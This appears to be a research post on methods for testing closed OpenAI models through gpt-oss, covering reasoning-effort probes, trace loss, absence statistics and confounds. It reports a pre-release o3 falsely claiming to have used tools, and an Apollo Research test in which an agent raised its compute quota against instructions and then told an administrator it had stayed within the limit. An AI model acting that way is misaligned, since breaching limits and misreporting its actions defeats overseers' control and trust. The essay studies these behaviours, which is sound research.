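If a larger test confirmed the pattern, it would show that o4-mini's accuracy depends less on long reasoning when questions are easy. That would help, for example, in choosing questions for a monitoring study. It would not show that o4-mini settles on an answer before it starts to write, because a model that reached its answer in the last line of a short trace could produce the same scores. Nor would it show that the rest of a long trace is performative, since the model might be checking an answer that it could still change.

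One would also expect this pattern from almost any reasoning model, so the ratio of probabilities is close to 1. A sharper test would use the gpt-oss probe to make predictions about individual questions. The researcher would sort a few thousand questions by whether gpt-oss's answer is readable early or late, and predict that o3 changes its answer between low and high effort more often on the late group. Changes of answer are a better measure than accuracy, because a settled answer can be wrong. The questions should include some harder than MMLU's, because o3 has little room to improve on MMLU and gained only half a point there.

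Suppose each group has 1,000 questions, and o3 changes 5% of its answers in the early group and 12% in the late group. The gap is 7 ± 2.4 points, which exceeds the 2-point threshold. Two runs at the same effort would show how much of the gap is ordinary randomness.

Difficulty remains the main rival explanation, since questions on which gpt-oss settles on an answer late are probably harder for every model. The researcher can match the two groups of questions on gpt-oss's accuracy at low effort, then check whether the grouping predicts changes in unrelated models as well as it does in o3. If it predicts changes clearly better in o3, it reflects something that OpenAI's models share. That would still be only indirect evidence that o3 commits to its answers early.

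Tests of recall would be a useful addition. OpenAI reports that o4-mini scored 20.2% on SimpleQA at low effort and 19.3% at high effort, while o3 scored 49.4% and 48.6%. These questions are hard, yet extra reasoning didn't help. How much reasoning helps evidently depends on both a question's difficulty and whether a model can reason its way to the answer. The probe studies of gpt-oss only partly separated these two factors.

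### False claims about tools

The second example carries a finding from o3 to gpt-oss. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, found that a pre-release version of o3 falsely claimed to have used tools. Transluce suggested that this happens partly because the model loses its earlier reasoning between turns of a conversation.

Suppose a user asks for the standard deviation of 40 numbers. The model, which has no tools, estimates the figure in its trace and reports it. The user then asks how it got the figure. The software has since deleted the trace, so the prompt contains only the first question, the model's answer and the new question. In the model's training data, people who report such figures have usually used a computer, so "I ran a short script" is a plausible reply. If the trace were still in the prompt, the model could read there that it had estimated the figure.

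Outsiders can't restore o3's raw trace, but they can use gpt-oss to test how losing the trace affects later turns. The gpt-oss software also drops the reasoning from past turns by default, as OpenAI recommends. The researcher lets gpt-oss-120b complete the first turn, then makes two copies of the conversation, one without the trace and one that keeps it in the analysis channel. Both continue with the same question. The libraries that prepare the prompt may delete the trace even from the second copy, so the researcher checks the final tokens to confirm that it is still there.

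Suppose the model makes a false claim in 30 of 100 conversations without the trace and in 12 of 100 with it. In 8 conversations it makes the claim both times, in 22 only without the trace, and in 4 only with it. The formula for paired answers gives a difference of 18 ± 9 points, which would be good evidence that losing the trace contributes to the false claims. The remaining 12 cases would need another explanation.

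Nobody seems to have published this comparison for gpt-oss. Several details would affect what it shows:

- Claims in the first answer need a separate count. If the model says in its first answer that it ran code, losing the trace afterwards can't be the cause.
- With no tools available, every claim to have run code is false. "Running this would give 4.2" is not such a claim.
- A third copy should contain a trace of similar length from another conversation. If it also reduces false claims, the change in format may matter more than the information in the trace.
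- A fourth copy could replace the trace with a one-line note such as "estimated by hand, no tools". If the note works as well as the full trace, the model mainly needs a record of what it did.

The experiment can also help distinguish guessing from concealment. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research in which an agent had 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500, and when an administrator later asked about the unusual usage, it said it had stayed within the original limit. A record of its past actions should make a model's reports more accurate if the model is only guessing about them, but might make no difference if it is hiding them.

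Researchers can also test the note in o3. The API lets them edit earlier turns of a conversation, so they can show o3 the same first answer with or without a sentence about how the model produced it. If the sentence reduces false claims by a similar amount in gpt-oss and o3, and the full trace also reduces them in gpt-oss, then the missing trace probably contributes to false claims in o3 too. Transluce studied an earlier version of o3, so researchers would first have to measure how often the released version makes such claims. If unrelated models improve just as much, then any model probably describes its past actions more accurately when it has a record of them.

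### When something never appears

Some findings are absences, such as the apparent lack of o3's odd vocabulary in gpt-oss traces. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of something that never turns up in a sample. Let p be the chance that any given token is a certain word. The chance of not seeing it in n tokens is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a word occurs at a true rate of p per token, the probability that it is absent from a sample of n tokens is 5% when np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of samples would lack the word. With no occurrences in two million tokens, the rate is below about 1.5 per million with 95% confidence.

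Because such words cluster, counting traces is safer than counting tokens, and more traces are better than longer ones. If the two million tokens come from 100 traces and none contains the word, fewer than about 3% of such traces contain it. If a trace with the word repeats it ten times on average, the upper limit on its rate is 15 per million tokens instead of 1.5.

The same rule applies to answers. If o3 makes no false claim about tools in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes 600 conversations with none. All these limits apply only to prompts like those in the sample.

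### Confounds

A difference between gpt-oss and a closed model may be due only to scale. Running both gpt-oss models gives some idea of how much size matters. On HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the health conversations, OpenAI reports that going from medium to high effort raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 26.9% to 30.0% but lowered gpt-oss-20b's from 12.9% to 10.8%. When the two open models disagree like this, researchers have little basis for predicting what a closed model of unknown size will do. If they agree, the finding is more likely to carry over, though o3's size may be well outside their range.

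Tools can hide the effect of reasoning. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b gains 42.1 points from low to high effort without tools. With tools it gains only 25.0, because tools already raise its low-effort score from 50.4% to 72.9%. If a researcher gave tools to only one model, the difference in gains could look like a difference in how much the models depend on their traces. With web search, a model may also find the answer to a benchmark question online. In one set of laboratory questions, OpenAI found that browsing raised o3's score by 7% and o4-mini's not at all. The simplest policy is to turn off all tools for every model, unless tools are the subject of the study.

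Hidden instructions are harder to rule out. A researcher running gpt-oss locally writes the whole prompt, including the system message. According to OpenAI, the o-series doesn't support a system prompt from the user, and outsiders can't see what the company may add. The same prompt can therefore reach the two models with different instructions around it. Putting the task and all instructions in the user message reduces the difference. The researcher can also run gpt-oss with several system messages, varying the date, the stated identity and the tone. If the effect appears with some of these messages but not others, hidden instructions could also explain a mismatch with o3.

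Silent changes to the model are less of a worry. When OpenAI cut the price of o3 in June 2025, some users suspected that it had substituted a cheaper version. Ted Sanders, a research manager at the company, replied that the weights were the same and that OpenAI never silently changes models in the API, apart from one chat model that it updates openly. Willison's *22 posts tagged “o3”* includes the reply. It is sensible to request the dated version, o3-2025-04-16, and to record when each answer was collected. OpenAI's assurance applies only to the API and doesn't cover pre-release versions like the one Transluce tested.

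Old scores are a bigger problem than updates, because the test can change even if the model doesn't. OpenAI reported a PersonQA hallucination rate of 48% for o4-mini in April 2025 but 36.1% in the gpt-oss model card that August, with accuracy at 36% both times. The grader, the instructions or the definition of a hallucination may have changed. A researcher who compared a new gpt-oss run with the April figure could find a 12-point difference unrelated to gpt-oss. Because o4-mini is no longer in the API, the best remaining options are to use scores from a document that reports both models' results from the same test, or to rerun gpt-oss with the original test code.
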